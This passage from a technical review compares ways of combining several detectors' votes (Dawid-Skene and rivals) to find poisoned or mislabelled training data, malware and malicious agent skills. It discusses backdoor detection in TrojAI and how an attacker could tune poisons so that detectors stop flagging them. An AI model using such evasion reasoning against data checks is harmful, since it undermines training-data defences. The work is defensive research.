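The largest gain came on a set of bird photographs with 39 votes each. Majority vote found 56% of the photographs in the rarer class, while Dawid-Skene found 85%. This could happen if most voters often missed the rarer class but seldom named it by mistake, because even a minority of votes for that class would then be strong evidence. Dawid-Skene gave no gain on a dataset of spam tasks, where it, majority vote and four other methods all found only 10% of the rarer class. Reweighting votes can't help if most voters are wrong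 in the same way.

The number of votes per item also mattered. On two-class datasets with at least ten votes per item, Dawid-Skene found 83% of the rarer class on average and majority vote found 73%. With fewer than five votes per item, Dawid-Skene found 68% and majority vote 69%. A defender with three or four detectors also has fewer than five votes per sample, but each detector can vote on every sample, whereas crowd workers often label only a small part of a dataset. This gives the model far more data on each detector's error rates.

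### Language models as judges

Sun and colleagues compared the same two methods on language-model judges. The judges decided whether responses in 20,000 dialogues contained false statements, whether 5,918 answers were truthful, and which of two chatbot responses people had preferred in 34,297 comparisons. The small judges had 7 or 8 billion parameters and the large ones around 70 billion. The accuracies were:

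| Task | Judges | Best single judge | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 10 small | 76.6% | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| False statements | 5 large | 80.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Truthful answers | 8 small | 69.8% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Truthful answers | 5 large | 83.9% | 83.6% | 84.1% |
| Preferred response | 9 small | 64.7% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Preferred response | 5 large | 70.8% | 70.6% | 70.6% |

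Dawid-Skene never did worse than majority vote, but beat it by at most 0.78 percentage points. For the small judges of truthful answers, both methods did about two points worse than the best single judge. The gains were small partly because the large judges were similarly skilled. Their accuracies on false statements ranged only from 77.5% to 80.2%, so the best weights were probably close to equal. Another reason is that these judges, like Kohli's nine, made some of the same errors, and neither method corrects shared errors.

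Separate error rates helped on preferred responses because some of the small judges favoured whichever response came first, and a confusion matrix can account for that bias. When Sun and colleagues removed the bias directly, by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers, Dawid-Skene's advantage over majority vote fell from 0.78 points to 0.14.

Two features of the experiment made the task easier than finding poison. For the truthfulness and preference tasks, Sun and colleagues used a few labelled examples to remove judges that did no better than guessing. Their version of Dawid-Skene also fixed the prevalence at 50%, which did little harm on the dialogue dataset, where exactly half of the responses were false, or on the truthfulness dataset, where 44% of the answers were true.

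### Detectors of machine-written text

Programs that try to recognise machine-written text are closer to poisoning detectors, because each looks for a different statistical trace. *FIBER* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen of them on 32,000 scientific papers, stories, news reports and reviews, half written by people and half by four language models.

FIBER is related to Dawid-Skene but learns from labelled texts. It combines the continuous score of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, with the yes-or-no votes of the other thirteen. It lets the accuracy of these thirteen depend on hidden properties of the text, such as its difficulty, instead of giving each detector a fixed TPR and FPR. This allows for shared errors on hard texts. The properties are unknown for a new text, so FIBER averages over the values it found among labelled texts of each class.

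Li and colleagues used four fifths of the texts for training and the rest for testing, and rotated the parts so that every text served as a test once:

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT, the most accurate single detector | 61.8% | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| Majority vote of all fourteen | 60.4% | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Vote with weights learned from labels | 59.7% | 79.7% | 26.2% |
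| FIBER | 62.0% | 64.2% | 54.2% |

Both votes did worse than DetectGPT alone, and even FIBER, trained on about 25,600 labelled texts, was only 0.2 points more accurate. But FIBER ranked texts better than Fast-DetectGPT alone, with an AUC of 0.664 compared with 0.600. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one. Li and colleagues did not test Dawid-Skene.

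The results do bear on the model's assumption that each detector has one TPR and one FPR. In separate tests on each kind of text, a detector called Rank caught 77.5% of machine-written scientific papers but only 7.9% of machine-written reviews. Its precision implies FPRs of about 18% and 5%. Rank was therefore about four times as likely to flag a machine-written paper as a human-written one, but only 1.5 times as likely to flag a machine-written review as a human-written one. A model that used a single TPR and FPR for Rank would be wrong about both kinds of text. Poisoning detectors could have the same problem on a training set that mixes papers, web pages and chat logs.

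### Choosing the best classifier

Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, use confusion matrices for a different purpose, which is to pick the most accurate of many classifiers with as few verified labels as possible. Their method, CODA, works as follows:

1. Add up all the classifiers' predictions for each item and treat the winning class as its label.
2. Compare each classifier with these labels to get a rough first estimate of its confusion matrix.
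3. Ask a person to label the item that would reveal most about which classifier is best.
4. Update the confusion matrices and repeat from step 3.

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with pools of 9 to 240 classifiers. They scored each method by regret, the accuracy lost by using its current choice instead of the best classifier, summed over the first 100 labels. CODA did better than five rivals on 18 tasks. In more than half of the tasks, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a classifier within one percentage point of the best. Removing the information from the first two steps made the early choices much worse, so agreement between the classifiers helped identify the good ones.

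On four tasks, however, CODA did worse than choosing items to label at random. In the two worst cases, its regret was 2.3 and 6.1 times that of random choice. Kay and colleagues traced both failures to unequal class sizes combined with biased classifiers. In one case, a task on toxic comments, the best classifier was right on 98% of the common class but only 54% of the rare one. CODA's initial estimate of the class sizes was too even, so it underrated this classifier. In the other case, the same error led it to choose a classifier that gave every item the same answer. CODA did well on other datasets with unequal classes, including one of wildlife photographs.

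### Seizures in newborns

Borovac, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2022), in *Ensemble Learning Using Individual Neonatal Data for Seizure Detection*, tested Dawid-Skene on a rarer kind of event. They wanted to let hospitals combine seizure detectors without sharing patients' brain recordings. To simulate this, they divided 38 newborns with seizures into between three and ten groups and trained one neural network on each group. Each item was a 16-second piece of a recording, and human experts supplied the correct answers. Each test used a newborn whose data was left out of training. A further test used more than 2,100 hours of recordings from 28 other newborns.

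The study compared four ways to combine the networks' outputs:

- majority vote
- the mean of the seizure probabilities
- a weighted mean, with weights learned from one group's labelled data
- Dawid-Skene

With three or four networks, all the methods performed about as well as a single network trained on all the data. With more networks, each had fewer newborns to learn from and became less accurate. The mean and weighted mean then missed more seizures. Dawid-Skene still found as many as the single network, but with six or more networks it raised more false alarms. These increased slowly in the first test and rapidly in the second, where seizures took up only 3.5% of an average recording. The weighted mean avoided the extra false alarms because the labelled data showed which networks raised many of them. Majority vote always did slightly worse than the plain mean.

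Borovac and colleagues suggest that a few poor networks may have skewed Dawid-Skene's results. The networks may also have made the same errors, since they all had the same design. Neighbouring pieces of a recording also overlapped by 12 seconds, so one disturbance could produce several false alarms in a row.

Despite these differences, the methods had similar AUCs, so they ranked the pieces about equally well and differed mainly in which ones they placed above the cut-off of 0.5. A defender who can inspect or delete only a fixed number of samples could avoid part of the problem by ignoring the cut-off and taking the samples with the highest posteriors.

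### Little evidence about rare positives

Of these tests, the seizure recordings have the rate of positives closest to a realistic poison rate. The most imbalanced dataset in Singer and colleagues' collection had one positive in twenty, but imbalance may have made Dawid-Skene perform worse even in this collection. Four of the five datasets on which it lost to majority vote on macro F1 were among the ten most imbalanced.

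One cause is that rare poisons provide little evidence about the TPRs. If a dataset of 10,000 samples contained 50 poisons and the defender knew which ones they were, the standard error would be 0.003 for detector B's estimated FPR but 0.065 for its estimated TPR. Adding clean samples would improve only the FPR estimate. Both estimates are less certain when the labels are hidden.

This uncertainty has little effect on how much a flag raises the odds of poison, but a large effect on how much the absence of a flag lowers them. Detector A, with a TPR of 0.90, should catch about 45 of the 50 poisons, but by chance it could easily catch 41 or 49. The defender would then estimate its TPR as 0.82 or 0.98. If A's FPR is 0.05, a flag multiplies the odds of poison by 16 in the first case and 20 in the second. The absence of a flag divides the odds by 5 in the first case and by 48 in the second. If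 B and C flag a sample and A does not, the sample's posterior therefore depends heavily on whether A happened to catch a few more or a few fewer of the 50 poisons.

The likelihood has a similar weakness, because nearly all of it comes from clean samples. In the running example, with 200 poisons among 10,000 samples, the true model's expected log-likelihood is about 100 higher than that of a model with no poison and independent votes. With 50 poisons, the advantage is only about 11. If B and C share some false alarms, so that their votes on clean samples have a correlation of 0.05, modeling that correlation raises the expected log-likelihood by about 12. At a correlation of 0.17, the gain is about 117. EM can therefore gain as much by using its positive class to explain a weak correlation between two detectors as by finding the poison.

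The assumed prevalence matters more too. As shown earlier, an EM run that starts from majority vote overestimates the prevalence at first. Fixing the prevalence at 50%, as Sun and colleagues did, would be much worse, because even with the correct error rates for A, B and C, the model would flag 676 clean samples instead of 49.

### Misleading scores

When poison is rare, the choice of score can decide which method appears to win. These are the expected results for the 10,000 samples with 200 poisons, with all error rates known:

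| Rule | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Poisons flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 98.0% | 50.0% | 0% | – |
| Detector A alone | 94.9% | 92.5% | 90% | 27% |
| Majority vote | 96.4% | 90.1% | 83% | 34% |
| Posterior above 0.5 | 98.8% | 81.3% | 63% | 72% |
| The same, with prevalence fixed at 50% | 93.1% | 93.7% | 94% | 22% |

Flagging nothing has higher accuracy than majority vote or detector A. Balanced accuracy corrects this, but it ranks the rule with the wrong prevalence first, because it weights both classes equally and so favors a rule that assumes they are equally common. Neither score measures how many clean samples the defender loses for each poisoned sample removed. A study has to report recall and precision together to show this.

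### A model for unequal classes

Singer and colleagues designed a model, CC-Rasch, for data with a rare class. It combines the separate error rates of Dawid-Skene with the item difficulties of GLAD. If item i belongs to class k, voter r labels it correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αᵣₖ − βᵢₖ))),

where αᵣₖ is the voter's ability on class k and βᵢₖ is the item's difficulty if it belongs to that class. With two classes, this requires about twice as many estimates as GLAD, so penalties keep the values close to the average for their class.

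The comparison also included PLAT, an earlier method for unequal classes. On the eight two-class datasets where the common class was at least three times as large as the rare one, the average results were:

| Method | Rare items found | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73% | 78.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 80% | 81.4% |
| PLAT | 88% | 78.1% |
| CC-Rasch | 89% | 80.2% |

CC-Rasch found the most rare items, but Dawid-Skene had the best balanced accuracy. The difference comes from false alarms, which are easiest to see on a single dataset. In one about products, 12% of the items were in the rare class and each item had three votes. The study gives recall and macro F1 for this dataset, and together with the class sizes these determine the precision:

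| Method | Rare items found | Flags that are right | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 61% | 57% | 0.766 |
| Dawid-Skene | 64% | 82% | 0.843 |
| CC-Rasch | 83% | 39% | 0.707 |
| PLAT | 89% | 24% | 0.567 |

Dawid-Skene clearly beats majority vote here, mostly by removing false alarms. A comparison of recall alone would hardly show this improvement. CC-Rasch finds more rare items, but most of its flags are wrong. A defender who mainly wants to avoid missing poisoned samples could still prefer it, though lowering the cut-off on Dawid-Skene's posteriors would also raise recall. The study did not compare the methods at equal numbers of flags, so it can't show which separates the classes better.

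In a second experiment, Singer and colleagues gave Dawid-Skene confusion matrices estimated from verified items. On unequal datasets, CC-Rasch still found more of the rare class, even though it used no verified labels. They conclude that good estimates of the voters' abilities are not always enough, and that modelling difficulty helps. The same caution applies here, because they compared only recall, which a method can raise by flagging more items.

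Some of the differences are also based on very few items. On the most unequal dataset, majority vote found 80% of the rare class and Dawid-Skene found 60%. Every recall reported for that dataset is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that the rare class contained only five items and that the two methods differed by one item.

Rarity is less of a problem for majority vote if there are many good voters. Singer and colleagues prove that, as the number of conditionally independent voters grows, majority vote labels every item correctly however rare the class is, as long as enough voters are good at each class. For example, if some detectors catch more than 90% of the poisons and the others catch almost none, more than 56% of the detectors must be good ones. The theorem also requires enough detectors that are good at recognising clean samples. This result is little reassurance to a defender with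 five detectors, most of which may be unable to detect the attack.

### Combining detectors when the answers are known

With enough verified items, a defender can learn how to combine the votes directly instead of inferring error rates from agreement. The weighted mean in the seizure study is an example. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the votes, is more flexible and would not need to assume conditional independence. In the earlier example with two trigger detectors and two label detectors, a tree could learn to flag a sample whenever both label detectors flag it, however the trigger detectors vote. But each branch would need its own verified poisons, which the defender rarely has.

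*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the TrojAI programme, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which several research teams built detectors for backdoored models. The evaluators planted triggers in models, so they knew which ones had backdoors. Some detectors looked for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters, while others worked backwards to find a trigger. The evaluators also tested ensembles of the teams' detectors.

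In TrojAI, each item was a whole trained model. The programme did not cover finding poisoned samples in a dataset, because organisations often use models from outside suppliers without access to the training data. Its results therefore provide little evidence about sample-level detectors. A defender who wanted to copy the approach for training samples would have to plant many types of poison and hope that they resembled the real ones.

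That hope may be misplaced even without an attacker. Reese and colleagues report that a detection method that works on image models often fails on language models. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with learned weights. On 1,712 texts from other sources, their weighted vote was 73.8% accurate, compared with 79.3% for a plain majority vote. FIBER's AUC on these texts was 0.889, below the 0.922 of Fast-DetectGPT alone. Using EM to re-estimate the distribution of Fast-DetectGPT's scores from the new, unlabelled texts raised FIBER's AUC to 0.911. This is a point in favour of methods like Dawid-Skene, which estimate error rates on the dataset at hand.

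### Votes without an adversary

TrojAI's evaluators planted their backdoors deliberately. Nobody designed the bird photographs or brain recordings to get past the voters, so the errors in those two benchmarks are ordinary mistakes. An attacker with access to the detectors can test poisons against them and keep only those that few detectors flag.

Suppose such an attacker lowers detector A's TPR from 0.90 to 0.30, while its FPR stays at 0.05. If B and C flag a sample and A does not, the probability that it is poisoned is 24%, but a defender who uses the old TPR would calculate 4%. Running EM on the poisoned dataset could in principle reveal A's new TPR, but only from the few poisons in it. If the attacker adjusts the poisons until A and B both flag them no more often than they flag clean samples, only C remains informative, and Dawid-Skene can no longer estimate the error rates.

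## Malware scanners and other deployed detectors

Antivirus software faces two conditions that the benchmarks left out. Attackers write files to evade it, and nobody knows the true label of most of the files it scans. VirusTotal, an online scanning service, passes each submitted file to more than 70 antivirus engines, and each engine reports whether it classifies the file as malicious. These votes form the same kind of table that a defender would have for training samples.

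### Antivirus votes as training labels

Developers of machine-learning malware detectors often take the labels for their training files from these votes. The widely used EMBER dataset, for example, derives its labels from VirusTotal results, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*. If the rule for combining the votes gives the wrong answer, the file enters the training set with the wrong label. Yang, Wang and colleagues also found that poisoning can work through the antivirus labels themselves, even when the labels combine the verdicts of 13 engines.

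The usual rule is a fixed threshold, which labels a file as malicious if at least t engines flag it. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their method, 82 used a threshold. Fifty of those set t = 1, which is the union rule, 24 set a higher t, and eight required a minimum share of engines. Ten papers relied on a few engines that their authors considered trustworthy, without a clear criterion. One used five engines, only two of which were on another paper's list.

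If all engines had the same TPR and FPR and erred independently given the true label, the posterior would depend only on the number of flags, so a correctly chosen threshold on that number would be the best possible rule. Suppose that each of 70 engines catches half of all malware and flags 1% of clean files. A threshold of one flag (t = 1) would label 51% of clean files as malware, while a majority vote would miss 55% of the malware. If half of the files were malicious, the model's threshold would be 11 flags, though any threshold from 6 to 20 would mislabel fewer than one file in 1,000.

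Real engines don't err independently. Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 new files every day for over a year. Some groups of engines gave highly correlated or identical verdicts, and some engines' verdicts appeared to follow those of others. Individual verdicts were also unstable, and more than half of all changes reversed the next day. Requiring at least t engines to flag a file before labeling it malicious kept most of this instability out of the labels when t was well chosen, but t = 1 was a poor choice.

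### Weighting the engines

Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues (2015), in *Better Malware Ground Truth*, replaced the threshold with essentially the two-class Bayesian version of Dawid-Skene, fitted by EM. They chose priors that treat about half of the files as malicious and expect engines to raise few false alarms but miss a lot of malware. Those expectations about engine errors would suit many poisoning detectors, but the prior that half the files are malicious would not suit a dataset where poison is rare.

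On 279,327 files, the model was consistently more accurate than every threshold rule. The reference labels came from later VirusTotal scans, on the theory that engines correct their mistakes as they learn more about a file. Zhu and colleagues say their daily scans contradict Kantchelian and colleagues' assumption that the verdicts had settled after four weeks. Later verdicts also can't reveal a mistake that the engines never correct. If some engines copy another, that engine may look more accurate than it is, because their later verdicts come to match its early ones.

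Kantchelian and colleagues also tried using logistic regression to learn the weights from files with known labels. With only 100 randomly chosen examples, it caught 80% of the malware at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 60% for the best threshold. This supports using trusted examples, but the result depends on malware being common in the sample. When poison is rare, 100 random training samples would probably contain none.

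Du, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth*, did not use Dawid-Skene, though they also assumed independent errors and fixed error rates for each engine. They treated the majority vote as the truth, counted each engine's apparent errors, and then corrected for the majority's own mistakes. Without the correction, this is the same as the first M-step of EM after a majority-vote start. The expected error in the prevalence is

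(1 − π) × (share of clean files the majority flags) − π × (share of malicious files it misses).

In the running example, this is the 2.9 percentage points by which the first M-step overestimated the prevalence. Du and colleagues validated their estimators on synthetic data, then applied them to VirusTotal. They found that no engine had both an FPR and a miss rate below 10%. Tests on synthetic data can show that the formulas work when the assumptions hold, but not whether real engines meet them.

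### ClarAVy and 50,000 malware families

Investigators also want to know a malicious file's family, the group of malware that shares its source code. Engines indicate the family in the names they give their detections, so the vote has thousands of possible answers instead of two. In *ClarAVy*, Joyce, Everett and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that applies an adapted form of Dawid-Skene to these names. They credit the developers of an earlier tool, TagClass, with first proposing Dawid-Skene for this task.

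The original Dawid-Skene model is too large for this task. With 50,000 families, one engine's confusion matrix has 2.5 billion entries. ClarAVy supports 103 engines, so at four bytes per entry the matrices would need more than 1 terabyte. The posteriors for 40 million files would need another 8 terabytes.

ClarAVy starts from a variational version of the model, which approximates the Bayesian calculation with repeated steps similar to those of EM. It then saves memory in two ways:

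- It stores a confusion probability for two families only if engines have named both of them for the same file at least once. In one test dataset, about 99.5% of possible pairs never occurred together, so the matrices shrink by a factor of about 200.
- It computes a file's posterior only over the families that at least one engine named for that file. This reduces the memory for posteriors by a factor of at least 500.

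Setting the missing confusion probabilities to zero can't rule out any candidate here, although a single zero can rule out a class in general, because two families named for the same file have by definition occurred together. The second shortcut is more restrictive, since the model can't give the right answer when no engine names the true family.

ClarAVy also has to deal with duplicate detectors, because some antivirus products license another company's engine, share an owner or copy other products' results. Joyce and colleagues compiled groups of products with known relationships. If several products in a group give the same family name, ClarAVy counts them as one vote. This prevents the most obvious double counting, but it can't correct for the other, poorly understood reasons that they say engines' verdicts are correlated.

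They tested the tool on two datasets with family labels that did not come from antivirus votes. MOTIF has 3,095 files, and the cleaned version of MalPedia has 9,847 files from 2,755 families. A plurality vote chooses the family that most engines name. The accuracies were:

| Method | MOTIF | MalPedia |
|---|---|---|
| TagClass with plurality vote | 37.4% | 33.9% |
| AVClass++ | 44.1% | 41.1% |
| AVClass with updated name lists | 54.1% | 44.1% |
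| ClarAVy with plurality vote | 60.0% | 51.2% |
| ClarAVy with weighted votes | 64.2% | 56.9% |

The last two rows differ only in how they combine the votes, so the adapted model adds about 4 points on MOTIF and 6 on MalPedia, a much larger gain than Dawid-Skene achieved with language-model judges. But even with a plurality vote, ClarAVy beats AVClass by about 6 points on MOTIF and 7 on MalPedia, because it is better at identifying family names and recognising when two names mean the same family. TagClass's developers reported about 56% for their Dawid-Skene version on a selected part of MOTIF. Joyce and colleagues could not reproduce this figure because the code was not public, and they suspect that the selection inflated it.

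Many of the remaining errors would have occurred under any weighting of the engines. For 18.6% of the MOTIF files, no engine named the true family, and for another 11.5% only one did. Some mistakes were also less serious than they appear from the scores. ClarAVy wrongly assigned 168 MalPedia files to the Zeus family, but 133 of them belonged to families derived from Zeus's source code.

The model's posteriors were badly overconfident, often close to 1 for the most likely family, although more than a third of the labels on MOTIF were wrong. Joyce and colleagues suspect that the large number of classes caused this, but errors shared between engines would have the same effect. They trained a separate classifier on files with known families to predict whether a label is correct. On MOTIF, labels with a confidence score of at least 70% were right about 90% of the time. A defender who wants to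 delete samples above a given posterior may likewise need trusted examples to measure how accurate the posteriors are.

### Scanners for agent skills

Agent skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads for a particular task. Anyone can publish one, and a malicious skill could tell the agent to steal passwords, so online marketplaces scan skills automatically. Skills are mostly ordinary text, so scanning them resembles screening training documents more closely than scanning programs does.

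Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, measured agreement between such scanners but did not use Dawid-Skene. On the marketplace ClawHub, the share of skills flagged ranged from 17% for Cisco's scanner to 42% for OpenClaw's. On another marketplace, Skills.sh, five scanners all examined the same 27,111 skills:

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
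| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

Of the skills with at least one flag, 72% had only one. Even so, all five scanners flagged 33 skills, far more than chance would predict. If five unrelated scanners had raised the same total number of flags, the expected number would be at most 0.13. Those 33 skills could be malicious, or they could be harmless but look suspicious to every scanner, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

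Holzbauer and colleagues then examined 2,887 cases in which both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3-based scanner had flagged a skill. They used a language model to compare each skill with the software project that contained it, and only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. If this second check is right, nearly all of the joint flags were false alarms, yet a model that assumes conditional independence would treat each joint flag as two separate pieces of evidence. The check could be wrong, however, because it used only short extracts from each project, and an attacker could put a malicious skill in a harmless-looking project.

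*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found even less agreement among three kinds of scanner on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal checks the bundled files for known malware, a static scanner checks code and text for dangerous patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector checks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. Only 0.69% of the skills were flagged by all three, and 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one. Chance-corrected agreement between pairs of scanners ranged from 0.045 to 0.082, where 0 means no more agreement than chance.

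This study also measures agreement only, though it suggests a model that combines the scanners as a next step. Its published counts are enough for the three-detector calculation described earlier. The calculation puts 38% of all skills in the positive class and gives these error rates:

| Scanner | Skills flagged | Estimated TPR | Estimated FPR | Malicious verdicts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
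| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 73% |
| Static scanner | 6.6% | 0.17 | 0.002 | 13% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 0.80 | 0.29 | 7% |

The last column comes from the marketplace's own review, in which a language model classified each skill using the scanners' results and other information. It labeled 206 skills malicious and another 25,504 suspicious. Together these make up 38% of the total, which is about the size of the Dawid-Skene model's positive class. This suggests that the positive class consists mostly of skills with risky permissions or instructions rather than malware, but the evidence is weak because the review also used the scanners' results.

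A defender looking for malware would get poor results from this solution. A skill that only SkillSpector flags has a posterior of 56%, while one that only VirusTotal flags has a posterior of 31%, which is below the prevalence. Of the 206 skills judged malicious, at least 110 had a flag only from VirusTotal and another 50 had no flags. Removing every skill with a posterior above one half would therefore miss at least 160 of the 206 and remove all 26,527 skills that only SkillSpector flagged.

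Scanners may therefore disagree because they detect different problems, like the trigger and label detectors in the earlier example. Low agreement is not evidence that they detect the same problem independently. Separate classes for malware and risky permissions would describe these skills better, but three scanners are too few to fit a three-class model.

Scanners that look for the same thing may share false alarms. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, scored six skill detectors separately against checked labels, using 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. They then examined 2,790 findings behind the false alarms. Of these, 36% flagged a skill for using passwords, settings or other local data, which it often did for a legitimate purpose such as logging in to its own service. Every detector that raised false alarms did so partly for this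 reason, so several of them may well flag a harmless skill that needs a password.

A detector's error rates can also change when its developer changes the underlying language model. With Qwen3.6, the detector skill-vetter caught 93% of malicious skills and flagged 6% of benign ones, while with GPT-5.4 it caught 95% and flagged 31%. A defender who combined votes from before and after such a change would need to treat them as votes from two detectors. Flags were also more reliable on the test set than they would be on a marketplace, because 60% of the test skills were malicious. If only 0.3% were malicious, as in the ClawHub review, about 4% of skill-vetter's flags would be correct even with Qwen3.6.

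### Checking labels without ground truth

Researchers can use votes from deployed scanners to measure how often the scanners disagree, which ones vote alike and whether their verdicts change over time. To find out which scanner is right, or how much malware all the scanners miss, they need some true labels from another source.

One way to test malware scanners is to make files whose true labels are known from the start. Zhu and colleagues produced 120 malicious files by disguising four ransomware programs, and used 236 harmless programs, 80 of them disguised in the same way. Some engines, including well-regarded ones, flagged many of the disguised harmless programs, apparently in reaction to the disguise. The engines' votes alone would not have revealed these errors, since several engines could have raised the same false alarms. But 120 variants of four programs represent very little of the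 malware in circulation.

Experts can also supply labels. *AV-Meter*, an early evaluation of antivirus labels, used more than 12,000 malware samples checked by hand. Manual analysis on a much larger scale is impractical, so *MOTIF* (2021) took its family labels from published reports by security organisations. *AndroTruth* (2025) does the same for Android malware and explains why labels from outside the voting system are necessary. If several engines make the same mistake, tools such as AVClass and ClarAVy may repeat it. However, datasets built from reports contain only malware that experts have chosen to write about.

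Inspecting a random sample takes less work, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. Two researchers checked 18 of Holzbauer and colleagues' flagged projects and judged all of them benign. Even if every judgment was correct, up to about 15% of the flagged projects could be malicious, at 95% confidence. Published labels need checking too. When Yang and colleagues reviewed 350 real skills that earlier datasets had labelled malicious, they confirmed only 243. Some of the others were merely risky or ambiguous, so people first have to agree on what counts as a positive item.

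Labels can also be evaluated by their usefulness for training detectors. *Maat* (2020) points out that Kantchelian and colleagues expected better labels to produce better malware detectors but did not test this. *Maat* therefore evaluates its labelling method partly by measuring the accuracy of detectors trained on its labels.

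## Experiments on mislabelled training data

Label errors are easier to study than malware because researchers can take a dataset with trusted labels, change some of them, and record which ones. They then know whether each item's label is wrong.

### Turning a label into a vote

The usual way to check labels is to train a classifier on part of the dataset, predict the classes of the remaining items, and vote 1 wherever the prediction differs from the given label. Cross-validation repeats this with different parts held out until every item has been checked. The items are held out because a classifier can memorise the wrong labels it trains on. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, compared 18 methods for finding label errors on nine English-language datasets. When they let a classifier judge the items it had trained on, the share of errors it caught fell by 82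 percentage points on one set of film reviews.

In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999), Brodley and Friedl used several classifiers to find wrong labels. Their majority filter discards an item if more than half of the classifiers disagree with its label, and their consensus filter discards it only if all of them do. These are the majority vote and the intersection described earlier, so the consensus filter keeps more wrong labels and the majority filter discards more correct ones.

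To replace these filters with Dawid-Skene, a defender must choose what the latent label represents. If the detectors vote on whether the given label is wrong, the latent label is a yes or no, and the prevalence is the fraction of given labels that are wrong. If each classifier instead names a class, the latent label is the item's true class. The given label is then used only at the end, when the defender flags every item whose estimated class differs from it. Estimating the true class largely avoids the problem of rare positives, because most classes are common even when errors are rare. But it excludes detectors that don't name a class, such as a perplexity filter, and it can't reveal a clean-label poison, whose given class is correct.

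### Eight detectors on tabular data

Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026), in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, combined eight detectors of wrong labels:

- Logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting are three kinds of classifier. Each one's score is 1 minus the probability it gives to the item's label.
- Confident Learning, a widely used method, compares the probability of the given label with that of the most likely alternative.
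- A nearest-neighbour classifier votes 1 if its prediction from the 15 most similar items differs from the label.
- Label propagation spreads labels between similar items and measures how badly the given label fits the result.
- Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor ignore the labels and flag items with unusual features.

The combined score is a weighted average. A small neural network computes the weights from 19 properties of the dataset, such as the number of classes and how strongly the columns are correlated. Ali and colleagues trained this network on benchmark datasets with planted errors, where they could measure how well each detector worked. Dawid-Skene would instead estimate the weights from the detectors' votes on the dataset being checked.

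To imitate human mistakes, which are most common on ambiguous items, the experiments trained a logistic regression on the original labels and flipped the 5% to 50% of labels it was least confident about. With two classes, if the classifier gives an item's correct label a probability of 0.2, it gives the flipped label 0.8, so a similar classifier will tend to agree with the error. At higher error rates, the flips also include items whose correct label is clear, which may be one reason detection generally improved as the error rate rose.

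On eight datasets of up to 1,500 items each, the combination and Confident Learning alone had "largely indistinguishable" overall results. The combination did better on a dataset of genetic variants, where its F1 was more than 0.05 higher at error rates of 40% and 50%. It did worse on a chess dataset at every error rate. To calculate F1, the researchers flagged exactly as many items as there were errors, which a defender could do only if they knew the error rate.

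The seven extra detectors may have helped so little because some added almost no information. With two classes, Confident Learning's comparison depends only on the probability of the given label. It also used logistic regression here, so it ranked items in nearly the same order as the logistic regression detector. The two outlier detectors were mostly ineffective because a wrong label doesn't make an item's features unusual. Ali and colleagues did not test equal weights, so their results can't show whether the learned weights improved on a simple average.

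### Repeated predictions from one model

nessie, the software toolkit that Klie and colleagues published with their comparison, includes a detector based on Dawid-Skene. One classifier predicts the class of each held-out item several times, with different parts of its neural network randomly switched off each time. Each repetition counts as a voter, and the latent label is the item's true class. The detector flags an item if the estimated class differs from the given label.

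The scores below are F1, combined over the nine datasets with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to bad results:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| One ordinary prediction | 0.49 |
| Dawid-Skene on repeated predictions | 0.48 |
| Majority vote of different models | 0.45 |
| Confident Learning | 0.39 |

Dawid-Skene beat the single prediction on two datasets, tied on three and lost on four. Klie and colleagues did not report a plain average of the repeated predictions, but Dawid-Skene had little room to improve on such an average. The parts switched off in each repetition are chosen at random, so no repetition is systematically better than another and the best weights are equal. The repetitions also gave nearly the same predictions, which Klie and colleagues found to be highly correlated when they tried to use the variation between them to flag wrong labels.

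The majority vote used seven different models for whole texts and four for words and phrases. It did worse than a single prediction from the chosen model on eight of the nine datasets, probably because weaker models' votes counted as much as the others'. Dawid-Skene would have had more to correct here, but Klie and colleagues did not apply it to these votes.

Klie and colleagues applied item response theory, a relative of GLAD that estimates an ability for each model and flags items on which better models do worse. On one dataset, it flagged 91% of the words, but nearly all the errors were among the 9% it did not flag. Klie and colleagues suspect that it had too few models to learn from. Another possible explanation for this pattern is a mirror-image solution, in which the method mistakes the worst models for the best.

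### Classifiers on different layers

Lu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, obtained more varied votes from a single network. Their method, SEPL, attaches six small classifiers to different layers of an image-recognition network. These and the network's original classifier are the seven voters, and each gives a probability for every class. The latent label is the image's true class.

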